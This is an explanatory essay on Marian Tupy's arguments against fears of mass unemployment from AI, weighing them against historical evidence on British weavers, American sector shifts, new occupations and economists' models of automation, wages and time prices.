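# Marian Tupy's arguments against fears of mass unemployment from AI

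## What has Marian Tupy said about AI and jobs?

Marian Tupy is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and the editor of HumanProgress.org, a website that collects long-run statistics on human well-being. He argues that machines have repeatedly changed the work people do without leaving them idle, and that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will probably do the same. Other writers, including Martin Ford and Daniel Susskind, expect AI to create too few new jobs to replace the ones it destroys, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023).

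Tupy grew up in communist Czechoslovakia, moved with his parents to South Africa, and took a doctorate in international relations at the University of St. Andrews in Scotland. He started HumanProgress.org after reading Matt Ridley's book *The Rational Optimist* in 2010. He told the psychologist Jordan Peterson, in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *10 Global Trends Every Person Should Know*, that the book was full of statistics he had never seen, even though it was his job to know them. In 2022 he and Gale Pooley published *Superabundance*, which argues that a growing population makes resources cheaper because people produce new ideas as well as consume resources. He was still making that case in Australia in 2026, as the Centre for Independent Studies' *In Conversation with Marian L. Tupy* (2026) records.

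Jobs are a side topic in most of this work, which borrows some terms from economics. Technological unemployment is the loss of work caused by machines or software, such as when a self-checkout till replaces a cashier. The dispute over AI is chiefly about lasting losses across a whole economy. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so it doubles if a farm grows the same amount of wheat in half the hours. The argument is over what happens to the people whose hours the farm no longer needs.

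Optimists often accuse pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Flo Crivello, founder of the AI-assistant company Lindy, gave the usual reply in Reason magazine, which is that human needs and wants are infinite, so there is always more to do. Tupy plainly rejects the assumption too, but he does not use the phrase "lump of labor" in either of his essays on the subject.

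General AI is AI that can do nearly every paid task at least as well as people can. Because much paid work is physical, this standard is broader than the common definition of "artificial general intelligence", which covers any cognitive task a human can perform.

### Three revolutions, and then robots

Tupy's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2017) starts from a forum of the same name that he chaired at Cato. The speakers were Randy Bateman, a robotics investor, and Adam Keiper, then editor of the magazine *The New Atlantis*. Tupy came away asking what would happen to society and to people's sense of who they are if human labor became obsolete, a question he treats as open.

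Tupy approaches the question of AI and jobs through three earlier upheavals. About ten thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers took up farming, which brought settled life, saving, stronger ideas of property, and a hierarchy of kings, judges and priests. The industrial revolution began in Britain some 250 years ago and brought new materials, engines, machines and factories. Farm workers fell from 40 percent of the American labor force in 1900 to 1.5 percent when Tupy wrote, to the dismay of "many a doomsayer". Yet average income worldwide, after inflation, rose from $3.50 a day in 1820 to $33 in 2010. The digital revolution, which he dates from the 1970s, did away with typewriters, telegrams and payphones. He writes that it caused "much economic dislocation" but no mass unemployment, and that total employment kept growing with the world's population. People ended up maintaining the computers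 that might have replaced them, like the "tech guy" whom everyone calls when a machine goes down.

After each of the three stories, Tupy repeats that "humanity has adapted", but his evidence differs each time. For farming, he cites new institutions and a new way of life but gives no figures. For industry, he cites higher incomes. He says directly that people kept their jobs or found others only when he discusses the digital revolution. He also doesn't say how long adapting took or how people who lost their livelihoods fared in the meantime.

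Later in the essay, Tupy turns to robots, which he expects to take over dangerous, dirty and demeaning jobs and to open up the two thirds of the earth that are inhospitable to people. But he warns that while earlier machines took over work that people did by hand, robots could make human brains less necessary too. According to a report he cites, loan officers, receptionists, paralegals, salespeople, drivers, security guards, fast food cooks and bartenders might soon be out of work. Further ahead, he adds, AI "might make even the highest of skills obsolete".

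This is a large concession. The tech guy kept a job because computers could not repair themselves or explain to a baffled office worker how they worked, and a machine that replaces brains might do both. Tupy does not discuss that possibility. He imagines two outcomes. In one, people win what he calls an evolutionary "arms race" by fusing with the machines and connecting their brains to a larger network, and he wonders whether the result would still be *homo sapiens* or something he names *homo roboticus*. In the other, people fail to adapt and a growing share have nothing meaningful to do. They become "jobless, pointless, bewildered, lazy and fat", a species he calls *homer simpsonicus*.

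He suspects the first is more likely. This is an odd reassurance about jobs, because the good outcome requires people to become partly machine. He does not predict anywhere in the essay that unaltered people will move into new occupations once robots can think.

Tupy extends his argument from the past to the future with a passage that the British historian Thomas Babington Macaulay wrote in 1830. Macaulay remarked that people in every age know things have improved up to their own time, yet nobody expects improvement in the next generation. He granted that one could not absolutely prove the pessimists wrong when they said that society had reached a turning point, but earlier generations had all said the same, "with just as much apparent reason". He asked on what principle people who have seen nothing but improvement should expect nothing but decline. Tupy ends by adding "On what principle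 indeed!"

Macaulay argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, whose record is so bad that they need an unusually good reason this time. He doesn't explain where new work comes from, and his argument is only as strong as his claim that the pessimists of each generation had equally good grounds. If people worried about AI have a reason that critics of the power loom lacked, the old mistakes count for less against them. Tupy had named one possible reason a few paragraphs earlier, when he wrote about brains.

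### From farms to factories to services

Two years later, in *What does the history of work tell us about its future?*, Tupy (2019) made a more conventional economic argument, with more numbers. He was responding to Donald Trump's complaint that Americans no longer make anything. Tupy argues that factory work was never the ideal form of employment, and that the kind of work most people do has been changing for about 250 years.

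Tupy writes that 80 to 90 percent of the world's people worked in agriculture before the industrial revolution. From the start of the 19th century, Western Europeans and North Americans moved into factories in large numbers. He says most of them moved willingly, for higher wages, more independence and a livelier life in town, although Karl Marx thought the repetitive work alienated workers from what they made, William Blake wrote of "satanic mills", and Charlie Chaplin later turned the assembly line into a comedy. The shift away from farming is still going on in poorer countries. Agriculture's share of the global workforce fell from 43 to 27 percent between 1991 and 2017, while industry's share rose from 9 to 23 percent in Vietnam and from 15 to 25 percent in India.

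Rich countries have since gone through a second shift, from factories to services. By Tupy's figures, manufacturing's share of American workers fell from about 35 percent in 1950 to 15 percent in 2000, while the share in services rose from about 18 percent in 1960 to almost 80 percent in 2000. The 1960 figure is almost certainly too low. With about a third of workers in manufacturing, it would leave nearly half on farms, in mines or on building sites, a larger share than his own figure for farm workers in 1900. Workers did move into services, but less suddenly than those numbers suggest.

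Tupy regards the shift to service jobs as a gain for workers. He says most service jobs are less physically arduous, more interesting and better paid than farm or factory jobs. They are also safer. In high-income countries in 2014, there were 7.8 deaths per 100,000 workers in agriculture, 3.8 in manufacturing and 1.5 in services.

Tupy expects farm employment in advanced countries to fall toward zero, and he thinks robots and AI are "likely to displace tens of millions" of manufacturing and service workers in rich countries. He gives no date or source for this. But he claims that the people who lose their jobs will not stay unemployed in large numbers.

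He has two reasons for thinking so. The first is that birth rates in rich countries have collapsed. Fewer births mean fewer people looking for work twenty years later, so an economy could lose many jobs without mass unemployment. This argument doesn't depend on new occupations, but it works only if the workforce shrinks about as fast as the jobs disappear, and Tupy does not compare the two rates. The second reason is that rich countries have skilled people and relatively open economies, which he expects to "unleash innovation in unexpected ways" and so create work for displaced workers. He does not name the new jobs, which would be hard to do if the innovation is unexpected, or explain why people would fill them if machines could do them too.

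Tupy is much gloomier about Africa. He writes that its population will keep growing well into the 22nd century, so falling birth rates offer no relief there. He blames badly run state schools for holding back skills, and he thinks rigid labor markets and a general lack of economic freedom leave African countries poorly placed to cope with automation. Millions of young Africans may have no prospect of meaningful employment, and he writes that "time will tell" whether they will force their governments to change or leave the continent. In 2019, then, Tupy thought that whether displaced workers find new jobs depends on schools, demography and how free people are to start new things.

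### What he has said since 2022

Tupy gave his fullest later account of machines and jobs in *Don't worry, things are getting better*, an interview with the Canadian news site The Hub on October 25, 2022. The interviewer, Sean Speer, asked him about creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for the way new products and methods wipe out old ones. Tupy used the example of driverless trucks, which a well-known American television host had said he would ban "in a heartbeat" to protect truckers.

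His reply contains something that neither essay has, a mechanism. Suppose a firm pays a trucker $80,000 a year and then buys a truck that drives itself. The firm now has $80,000 to spend on something else, and money saved in this way "has to flow into creation of jobs in other parts of the economy". The trucks would arrive over many years, he thinks, which gives drivers time to retrain or look for another career. Productivity gains of this kind make everybody better off in the long run. (He ignores the price of the truck, which would make the saving smaller, though the money paid for it also goes to somebody.)

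Tupy acknowledges that every innovation displaces someone. He told Speer that "somebody's going to get it in the neck, and that's not pleasant". Hundreds of thousands of secretaries lost their jobs to desktop computers and email. Ottoman scribes, who faced redundancy, led the opposition to printed books, so the empire got them much later than Europe did. People in Venice resisted Arabic numerals because Roman ones kept more clerks busy. Tupy asks at which of these points the world should have stopped.

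Tupy does not mention the Luddites in this interview or the two essays, though these English textile workers, who smashed machinery in the 1810s, are the usual example in arguments of this kind. In *The AI Debate*, an essay for the Human Progress newsletter, his colleague Saul Zimet (2026) finds "luddite sentiments" in the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who wrote in 1933 that new industries had absorbed displaced workers only for a while and that there was no longer enough work to go round. Zimet sees the same fear in present-day senators such as Bernie Sanders, who says that AI "kills jobs".

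The site's most direct case against AI unemployment, *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also came from other people. In it, Human Progress' Chelsea Follett interviewed Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who argued that robots and AI will not cause mass unemployment. Tupy may well agree with both pieces, but Zimet and Richards made the arguments in them.

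Tupy mentioned AI only in passing in another conversation from 2022, which The Atlas Society (2023), an organization that promotes the ideas of Ayn Rand, later published as a transcript. He was explaining why he worries about falling birth rates. Only people produce new ideas, he said, so fewer people would mean slower growth. The one exception he allowed was that Elon Musk or somebody else might one day succeed in creating AI, which could help a smaller population "to cope and produce more value". This is compatible with his 2019 view that falling birth rates would soften the effect of AI on jobs, but in 2022 he discussed AI only as a help and did not mention the people it might displace.

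He also told the same audience that a productive farmer driving a combine harvester earns far more per hour than an ancestor with a scythe did. This claim is about wages as well as the number of jobs, and it underlies the "time prices" in *Superabundance*, which measure how many hours people must work to buy things.

Tupy has expressed more general doubts in several interviews. "I'm not predicting that things need to work out," he said on The Bill Walton Show in 2023. He then listed a massive war, a worse pandemic and suffocating bureaucracy as things that could end the run of progress, but not mass unemployment from AI. Neither the worry about human brains nor the idea of merging with machines appears in the 2019 essay or the interview with The Hub.

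More recently, the New Zealand Taxpayers' Union listed "what AI might mean for the future of work" among the topics of a podcast it recorded with Tupy, released on April 2, 2026, but its summary does not give his answer. The fullest statements of his view that are easy to find are still the 2017 and 2019 essays and the conversation with The Hub. All of them predate ChatGPT, which came out about a month after that conversation. When Tupy wrote about software that could replace brains, he was describing something he expected in the future.

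### His claims, one by one

Tupy's case contains several claims, and some of them could be wrong while others hold:

1. Farming, industry and computers each upset the way people worked, and people adapted every time.
2. The digital revolution did not cause mass unemployment.
3. Past pessimists had reasons that looked as good as today's and were wrong, so today's pessimists are probably wrong too.
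4. The moves from farms to factories and then to services gave most workers better jobs.
5. Robots and AI will displace tens of millions of workers in rich countries.
6. Falling birth rates will help to keep that from becoming mass unemployment.
7. Skilled people in open economies will come up with new work for those displaced.
8. Many African countries are badly placed to do the same.
9. Money that firms save through automation creates jobs elsewhere in the economy.
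10. Rising productivity lifts wages and makes everybody better off in the long run, though some people lose their jobs along the way.
11. Robots and AI, unlike earlier machines, may reduce the need for human brains and in time make even the highest skills obsolete.

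## What happened to workers in earlier waves of automation?

Tupy's essays leave out how displaced workers fared and how long they waited for life to improve. In the British cotton industry, the number of jobs grew while many workers became much poorer.

### Spinners and handloom weavers

Machines took over cotton spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, before they took over weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 after 1780 and 300 by about 1795. People who had spun at home lost that income. But the cheap yarn still had to be woven into cloth by hand, and many former spinners took up the handloom, which was easy to learn and cheap to set up in a cottage. By one account, weavers in the good years before 1800 earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

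A handloom weaver's weekly pay then fell from about 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, while consumer prices rose slightly between the early 1800s and the 1820s. A parliamentary committee reported that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers had petitioned for that inquiry and had some reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson find the same fall in other records, including accounts by people with no sympathy for the weavers.

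Most of these weavers never became unemployed in the ordinary sense. There were 108,000 of them in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820, and the number hardly fell before the early 1830s. They stayed at their looms and worked longer hours for less pay, a disaster that job counts alone would not have shown. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but most also had nowhere else to go, since the new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

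The power loom's role in the fall of handloom weavers' pay is less clear than most accounts suggest. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. But average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, while factory pay barely moved, so weavers' pay must have been falling well before they had many machines to compete with. Part of the cause was probably overcrowding in a trade that anybody could enter. The power loom then removed any chance that pay would recover. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver in a cottage.

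### What the Luddites wanted, and when wages rose

The Luddites, active from 1811 to 1816, were involved in three different disputes, according to Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers mostly objected to low wages and their employers' practices. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been a convenient target in a quarrel with factory owners. Only the well-organized wool croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth, clearly set out to slow mechanization. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. Their anger fed into the August 1819 demonstration for political reform in Manchester, which soldiers broke up, killing as many as 18 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

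Mokyr and his co-authors find no large-scale technological unemployment in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, and Acemoglu and Johnson agree that there was no mass unemployment. People complained more often about the factories' long hours and miserable conditions than about a shortage of work. This evidence supports Tupy's argument about employment.

The historical evidence supports Tupy much less on wages, and historians disagree about when they rose. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer price data that show real wages across the British economy staying roughly flat until the 1820s or later, with steady growth only from the mid or late 1830s. Another well-known price series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, puts the first gains in the 1810s. Mokyr and colleagues cite Charles Feinstein's estimates that wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They add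 that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

The weavers' children had better prospects. They could work in the mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, and after 1840 more people whose trades had disappeared could emigrate to North America. Mokyr and his co-authors therefore describe the end of the cottage trades as a problem largely confined to one generation. That is fair for the economy as a whole, but for the weavers themselves the harm could last the rest of their working lives.

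The fall in handloom weavers' wages also counts against the passage Tupy quotes from Macaulay, who in 1830 saw "nothing but improvement behind us". Weavers that year earned less than a third of what they had earned in 1806.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand ...". In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he admitted that his opinions had changed considerably. He now thought that replacing human labor with machines was often "very injurious" to workers.

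Ricardo assumed that employers pay wages out of a limited stock of capital. If a manufacturer uses part of that stock to build a machine, less remains for wages, and he may have to employ fewer people even as his profits rise. Ricardo wrote in the new chapter, quoted in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, that the same cause that raises a country's net revenue may "render the population redundant". But according to Mokyr and his co-authors, he regarded this as a rather special case and expected higher productivity to eventually increase saving and the demand for labor.

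We can only partly explain why Ricardo came round to this in 1821. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, so theory alone had not persuaded him. Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers did, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. From 1819 he sat on the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which governed relief for the destitute, and there he would have seen plenty of evidence that people in work could not live on their wages. In a private letter of June 1821, Ricardo also wrote that there would be "no demand for labor" if machines could do all the work people did, which the spinning machine and the power loom came nowhere near doing.

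### Where the farm workers went

Other estimates support Tupy's figures for the share of American workers in farming, which are 40 percent in 1900 and 1.5 percent in 2017. Urquhart (1984), in *The employment shift to services*, puts the share for 1900 at 38.0 percent, counting forestry and fishing as farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sector employment shifts around the world* (2012) gives 1.6 percent for 2011.

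Urquhart's figures fit less well with Tupy's sequence of farms, then factories, then services.

| Year | Farming | Mining, construction and manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 64.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| 1900 | 38.0% | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| 1940 | 18.3% | 33.1% | 48.6% |
| 1962 | 7.8% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| 1982 | 3.6% | 27.2% | 69.2% |

Between 1850 and 1900, services' share of the workforce grew slightly more than industry's. Between 1900 and 1940, farming's share fell by about 20 percentage points, while services gained 17 and industry less than 3. As farming declined in the United States, employment grew mostly in shops, offices, schools and railways.

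These figures are shares of the workforce, so they don't show which jobs individual workers moved into. From 1952 to 1982, farm employment roughly halved to 3.6 million, while service employment doubled to about 69 million. Even if every person who left farming in those years had taken a service job, they would have filled only about a tenth of the new ones, so most of these jobs did not go to workers replaced by tractors and combine harvesters. Urquhart concludes that most of the growth came from a larger labor force, and especially from women taking paid work.

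Many farm families moved to cities, partly because of the tractor. National figures can't show whether farmworkers changed occupations themselves or stayed until old age while their children took other work. The second path is plausible for many families because farming took about eighty years to shrink from 38 percent of the workforce to under 4 percent, long enough for much of the change to happen between generations.

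The transition was harder in the 1930s, when farms were mechanizing while jobs elsewhere were disappearing. According to the US Census Bureau's table *Nonfarm Establishments* (2003), the number of nonfarm jobs fell from 31.3 million in 1929 to 23.6 million in 1932 and did not pass its 1929 level until 1940. Ewan Clague, who later became Commissioner of Labor Statistics, argued in 1935 that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. He expected the surplus of older workers to be "eliminated by age and death". Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, countered in 1939 that the unemployment had "little to do with machines". Later events fit her view better, as nonfarm employment reached 42.4 million in 1943, during World War II, while farms remained mechanized.

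### Tupy's figure for service workers

Tupy says that about 18 percent of workers were in services in 1960 and almost 80 percent in 2000. The 2000 figure is right, but the 1960 figure is far too low. In the Census Bureau's table, services made up 62.3 percent of nonfarm jobs in 1960 and 80.5 percent in 2000. With farm workers included, Urquhart gives a share of 56.0 percent for 1957 and 59.1 percent for 1962, so the 1960 share was a bit under 60 percent, more than three times Tupy's figure.

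He may have mixed two definitions of services. Official statistics also had a narrower "services" category, which covered work such as health care, hotels and business services but left out shops, banks, transport and government. It made up 13.6 percent of nonfarm jobs in 1960, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 18.3 percent of private-sector jobs in 1972. Or he may have taken a figure from the wrong century, since Urquhart gives 17.8 percent as the share for 1850.

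The mistake doesn't overturn his argument, but it greatly exaggerates how fast a workforce has changed. The real increase over those forty years was about 18 percentage points of nonfarm jobs, while Tupy's numbers imply more than 60.

### Typists, tellers and programmers

His claim that computers caused no mass unemployment is better supported. The United States had 70.9 million nonfarm jobs in 1970, around when Tupy says the digital revolution began, and 131.7 million in 2000, while the population grew by less than 40 percent. There were recessions in those years, but no lasting collapse in the number of jobs.

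Occupations fared very differently. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) compared which American occupations were adding workers and new job titles before and after 1980. The lists below show how occupations did relative to others, so some in the right-hand column may have kept growing slowly.

| Period | Growing quickly | Falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Typists, secretaries, bookkeepers, office machine operators, mechanics | Elevator operators, lumbermen, railroad switchmen, dressmakers |
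| 1980–2018 | Software developers, registered nurses, educational counselors, hairdressers | Typists, secretaries, bank tellers, machinists |

Office work, including typing and secretarial jobs, absorbed large numbers of people in the middle of the twentieth century, and then computers took over much of it. Jobs that take in workers displaced by automation may later be automated themselves.

Computers threatened routine work from early on. A 1960 government case study, quoted in Bank of England slides, found that a little over 80 percent of employees affected by automation were in routine jobs. After 1980, the losses fell heavily on clerical and production jobs that paid mid-level wages and did not require a degree. Graduates moved toward new professional work. For people without degrees, new work shifted mainly toward low-paid personal and health services, and to a lesser extent toward professional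 jobs.

It is hard to give a date by which those workers had recovered. Acemoglu and Johnson write that real wages for less educated Americans have fallen significantly since 1980. According to figures cited by Knowable Magazine, inflation-adjusted household income rose by 165 percent for the highest income group between 1981 and 2021 and by 38 percent for the lowest. Computers were only one cause, since competition from Chinese imports also destroyed factory jobs. Tupy states that most service jobs pay better than factory jobs, but a machinist who moved to a job in a care home would probably have earned less.

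### How much of today's work is new

The best evidence for Tupy's optimism about unexpected new jobs comes from the same study by MIT economist Autor and his co-authors. They used the US Census Bureau's filing practices to estimate how much of today's work did not exist in 1940.

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Clerks then match each answer to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When a description that fits no existing title keeps turning up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, using software and extensive manual checking to exclude rewordings. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already there. Airplane designers entered the index in 1950, mental-health counselors in 1970, conference planners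 in 1990 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018", a paper by David Autor and three colleagues, estimates that roughly 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's index of occupations since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. Autor told MIT News that about six in ten of today's jobs "didn't exist in 1940", which is a little stronger than the method allows, because a title counts as new when the work becomes common as a specialty, even if people did it before. Sommeliers, for example, were added only in 2010, though people were already recommending wine.

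The 60 percent is also an estimate in a more basic way, because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that workers spread evenly across the titles within a broader occupation:

workers in new titles = (new titles ÷ all titles) × workers in the occupation

If an occupation has 100 titles, 60 of them new, and employs a million people, the formula counts 600,000 of them as doing new work. A check against the full 1940 census found that occupations with more new titles employed more people, but the increase was less than one for one, which suggests that the formula can overstate new work. It can also understate it, because the bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles, and these inflate the count of old ones. The exact percentage therefore looks unreliable, although the broader finding that a great deal of work is new looks sound.

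The source of new work is just as important to Tupy's argument. The researchers used the text of American patents to separate two kinds of invention. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled descriptions of the tasks workers perform. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine, for instance, matched the work of mail handlers. They classed a patent as augmentation, meaning it could make workers' output better or more varied, if it resembled what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the beauty trades. Many occupations were matched with many patents of both kinds.

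New job titles tended to appear in occupations where technology augmented workers, while automation did not predict where they would appear. Demand also mattered, with new titles appearing faster in occupations that benefited from changes in the age of the population and more slowly in those exposed to Chinese imports. So a machine that replaces workers does not by itself create their next jobs, which have to come from other inventions or from greater demand.

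Over the whole period, 10 percent more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 percent a decade, while 10 percent more exposure to automation lowered it by 0.42 percent. The balance seems to have worsened after 1980. In the estimates designed to isolate cause and effect, the gain from augmentation fell from about 0.52 to 0.28 percent, and the loss from automation grew from about 0.28 to 0.51 percent. The pre-1980 figures are imprecise, though simpler estimates moved in the same direction. Autor and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that automation "may be pulling ahead", but they call this tentative because their measures are too new to establish whether automation has accelerated.

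### Who gets the new jobs

New occupations help only the displaced workers who can get into them. Autor and colleagues used individual answers from the 1940 census to see who held new job titles. People with at least some college education were about 25 percent more likely to be in new work than people who had not finished high school. Those in new work also earned about 6 percent more than similar people in older jobs. A follow-up study, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *What makes new work different from more work?*, found that this extra pay fades as more people learn the skill, so a laid-off worker who first has to retrain may miss out on it.

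Circumstances can help more people get into new kinds of work. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, the same follow-up research looked at American counties where new plants went up during the Second World War. In 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of work was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties. The effect was small, but those who benefited included people who had already lived there in 1940 and might otherwise have had to move.

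Tupy is right that none of these waves left a whole economy with lasting mass unemployment, but much of the damage was lower pay for people who kept working. National totals also combine generations, so a weaver's son who became a telegraph operator counts as a recovery even if his father never earned 20 shillings a week again.

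## Can rising productivity keep people in work and raise their wages?

British cotton workers produced far more per hour in 1830 than in 1800, yet handloom weavers earned far less. Rising productivity doesn't automatically raise everyone's wages, so Tupy has to explain how the gains reach workers. In his interview with The Hub, he argued that the $80,000 a firm saves by replacing a trucker has to create jobs elsewhere.

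The firm can use the money it saves to cut its prices, pay its shareholders more or buy more trucks. But the trucker received all $80,000 as wages, while only part of what shoppers and shareholders spend becomes somebody's wages. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and software. Workers as a whole can therefore earn less even if all the money is spent, unless the economy grows enough to make up for their smaller share.

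### Three effects on the demand for labor

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. People or machines can do each of these tasks, and automation moves some of them from people to machines.

Driverless trucks would take over a task that people do, and this displacement effect would lower the demand for labor. Cheaper freight would also let shops sell more, so they would need more staff for the work that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect, in which automation lowers costs, output grows, and demand for labor rises. Driverless fleets might also need remote supervisors, a job that hardly existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it the reinstatement effect when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

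They measure the demand for labor by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value of output × workers' share of it

Displacement reduces the workers' share, reinstatement raises it, and higher productivity raises output. For small changes, the percentages roughly add up:

change in demand for labor ≈ productivity effect + reinstatement effect − displacement effect

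Workers' total pay rises when the productivity and reinstatement effects together exceed the displacement effect. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and workers receive $60. If automation cuts their share to 54 percent, output has to rise to just over $111 for them to receive more than $60. If new tasks bring their share back up to 57 percent, output has to rise to just over $105.

A bigger wage bill can mean more jobs, higher pay or some of both, and the model doesn't settle which.

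Mediocre machines can be worse for workers than brilliant ones. If a driver costs a firm $80,000 a year, replacing him with a driverless system that costs $20,000 a year saves the firm $60,000. A system that costs $75,000 saves only $5,000, but the driver still loses his job. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions like the second system "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example.

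Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects for the American private sector since World War II:

| Effect on the wage bill per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Actual growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

The sum was positive in both periods, which supports Tupy. But it was much smaller after 1987, and the wage bill per person hardly grew after 2000. Most of the slowdown came from weaker productivity growth, so Tupy has good reason to want faster productivity growth. The rest came mainly from faster displacement and slower reinstatement.

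These figures are indirect estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo couldn't observe displacement, so they inferred it from falls in an industry's labor share that changes in wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain. A change in employers' power over pay could distort the result. But they found that the shift against workers was larger in industries with more robots and more routine jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at an earlier case that better supports Tupy's argument. Between 1850 and 1910, workers' share of the value produced on American farms fell from 33 to 17 percent as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. Demand for labor across the economy rose anyway, because activity moved into industry, where workers' share was higher and grew from 47 to 55 percent by 1890. They find no offsetting effect as strong after 1987. In June 2026 Acemoglu said on a Goldman Sachs podcast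 that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He expected AI to cause net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years.

### How much more will people buy?

In a single industry, rising productivity can increase or reduce the hours of work needed, depending on how much sales grow. Suppose 100 units of a product take 100 hours to make, and then productivity doubles to two units an hour. Sales have to double to 200 units to keep hours the same. If they rise only to 150 units, the industry needs 75 hours of work, and if they rise to 250, it needs 125.

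People wanted much more cotton cloth once it became cheap. Demand for food didn't grow as much because people can eat only so much, and farm employment shrank. Working hours lost in one industry can still be replaced in another if customers spend the money they save on that industry's products, and Tupy's argument depends on this.

Some employers expect AI to increase employment, as rising productivity did in the cotton industry. KPMG's American chief executive, Tim Walsh, thinks his firm will end up with more employees because it can handle more business (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). His prediction assumes that demand for accounting and consulting will grow faster than productivity.

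Pay may fall even if the jobs survive. Neil Thompson of MIT gave two examples on the Goldman Sachs podcast. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so the number of drivers rose and their pay fell. Spell-checkers replaced the easy part of proofreading, so fewer proofreaders were employed, but they did harder work for better pay. Employment and wages moved in opposite directions in both cases, so evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

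### What time prices measure

Tupy's best evidence that ordinary workers gain from productivity comes from the time prices in *Superabundance*, which he and Pooley calculate with a simple formula:

time price = money price ÷ hourly income

Tupy used a chocolate bar to explain to The Hub how prices can be measured in working time. If the bar costs $1 and you earn $10 an hour, you work six minutes to buy it. If the price later doubles to $2 but your pay triples to $30 an hour, you work only four minutes, so the bar has become cheaper for you. This method needs no inflation adjustment because it compares each price with pay from the same year.

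One table in the book covers 35 finished goods, including appliances and clothes. The average time price of these goods for American blue-collar workers fell by 72.3 percent between 1979 and 2019, as Tupy reported on Human Progress. The work that bought one unit in 1979 bought 3.61 in 2019. This large gain came while computers and robots were spreading. Tupy acknowledges in the same article that hospital care, college tuition and childcare have come to require more hours of work. Otherwise the exceptions seem to be few. Economist Writing Every Day's *"Superabundance" Review* (2022) mentions gold and crude oil, which became slightly less affordable for American workers between 1960 and 2018.

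Tupy and Pooley state in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) that time prices fall only while hourly income grows faster than money prices. Mass automation could break this condition. As an illustration, suppose AI cuts the price of a good from $10 to $5 but also cuts a worker's wage from $20 an hour to $5. The time price, meaning the work needed to buy the good, doubles from half an hour to one hour.

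The time price is undefined for somebody with no wage, because the formula would divide by zero. That person may still be able to buy the good with savings, benefits or dividends, but time prices don't measure that ability. An average wage for people in work also leaves out everybody who has lost a job.

The choice of income matters too. In the Cato Unbound article, Tupy and Pooley divide the prices of five metals by the world's economic output per hour worked rather than by pay. If AI let an economy produce twice as much in half the hours, output per hour would quadruple. By this method, the time price of a metal whose money price stayed the same would fall by three quarters, even if nobody got a raise. The figures for finished goods avoid this problem by using blue-collar pay, including benefits, so they would be better to watch if AI starts replacing workers on a large scale.

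### Fewer jobs or shorter weeks?

When there is less work to do, people can work shorter hours instead of losing their jobs. Tupy (2018), in *Market capitalism has achieved what Karl Marx always wanted*, argues that markets have already given workers the shorter hours Marx hoped for. In the version on Human Progress, he writes that the average workweek in industrializing countries fell from about 70 hours in 1830 to 60 in 1890, 50 around 1920 and under 40 today. Between 1950 and 2017, yearly hours per worker in rich countries fell by 18.4 percent, from 2,123 to 1,732, while income per person rose by 410 percent after inflation.

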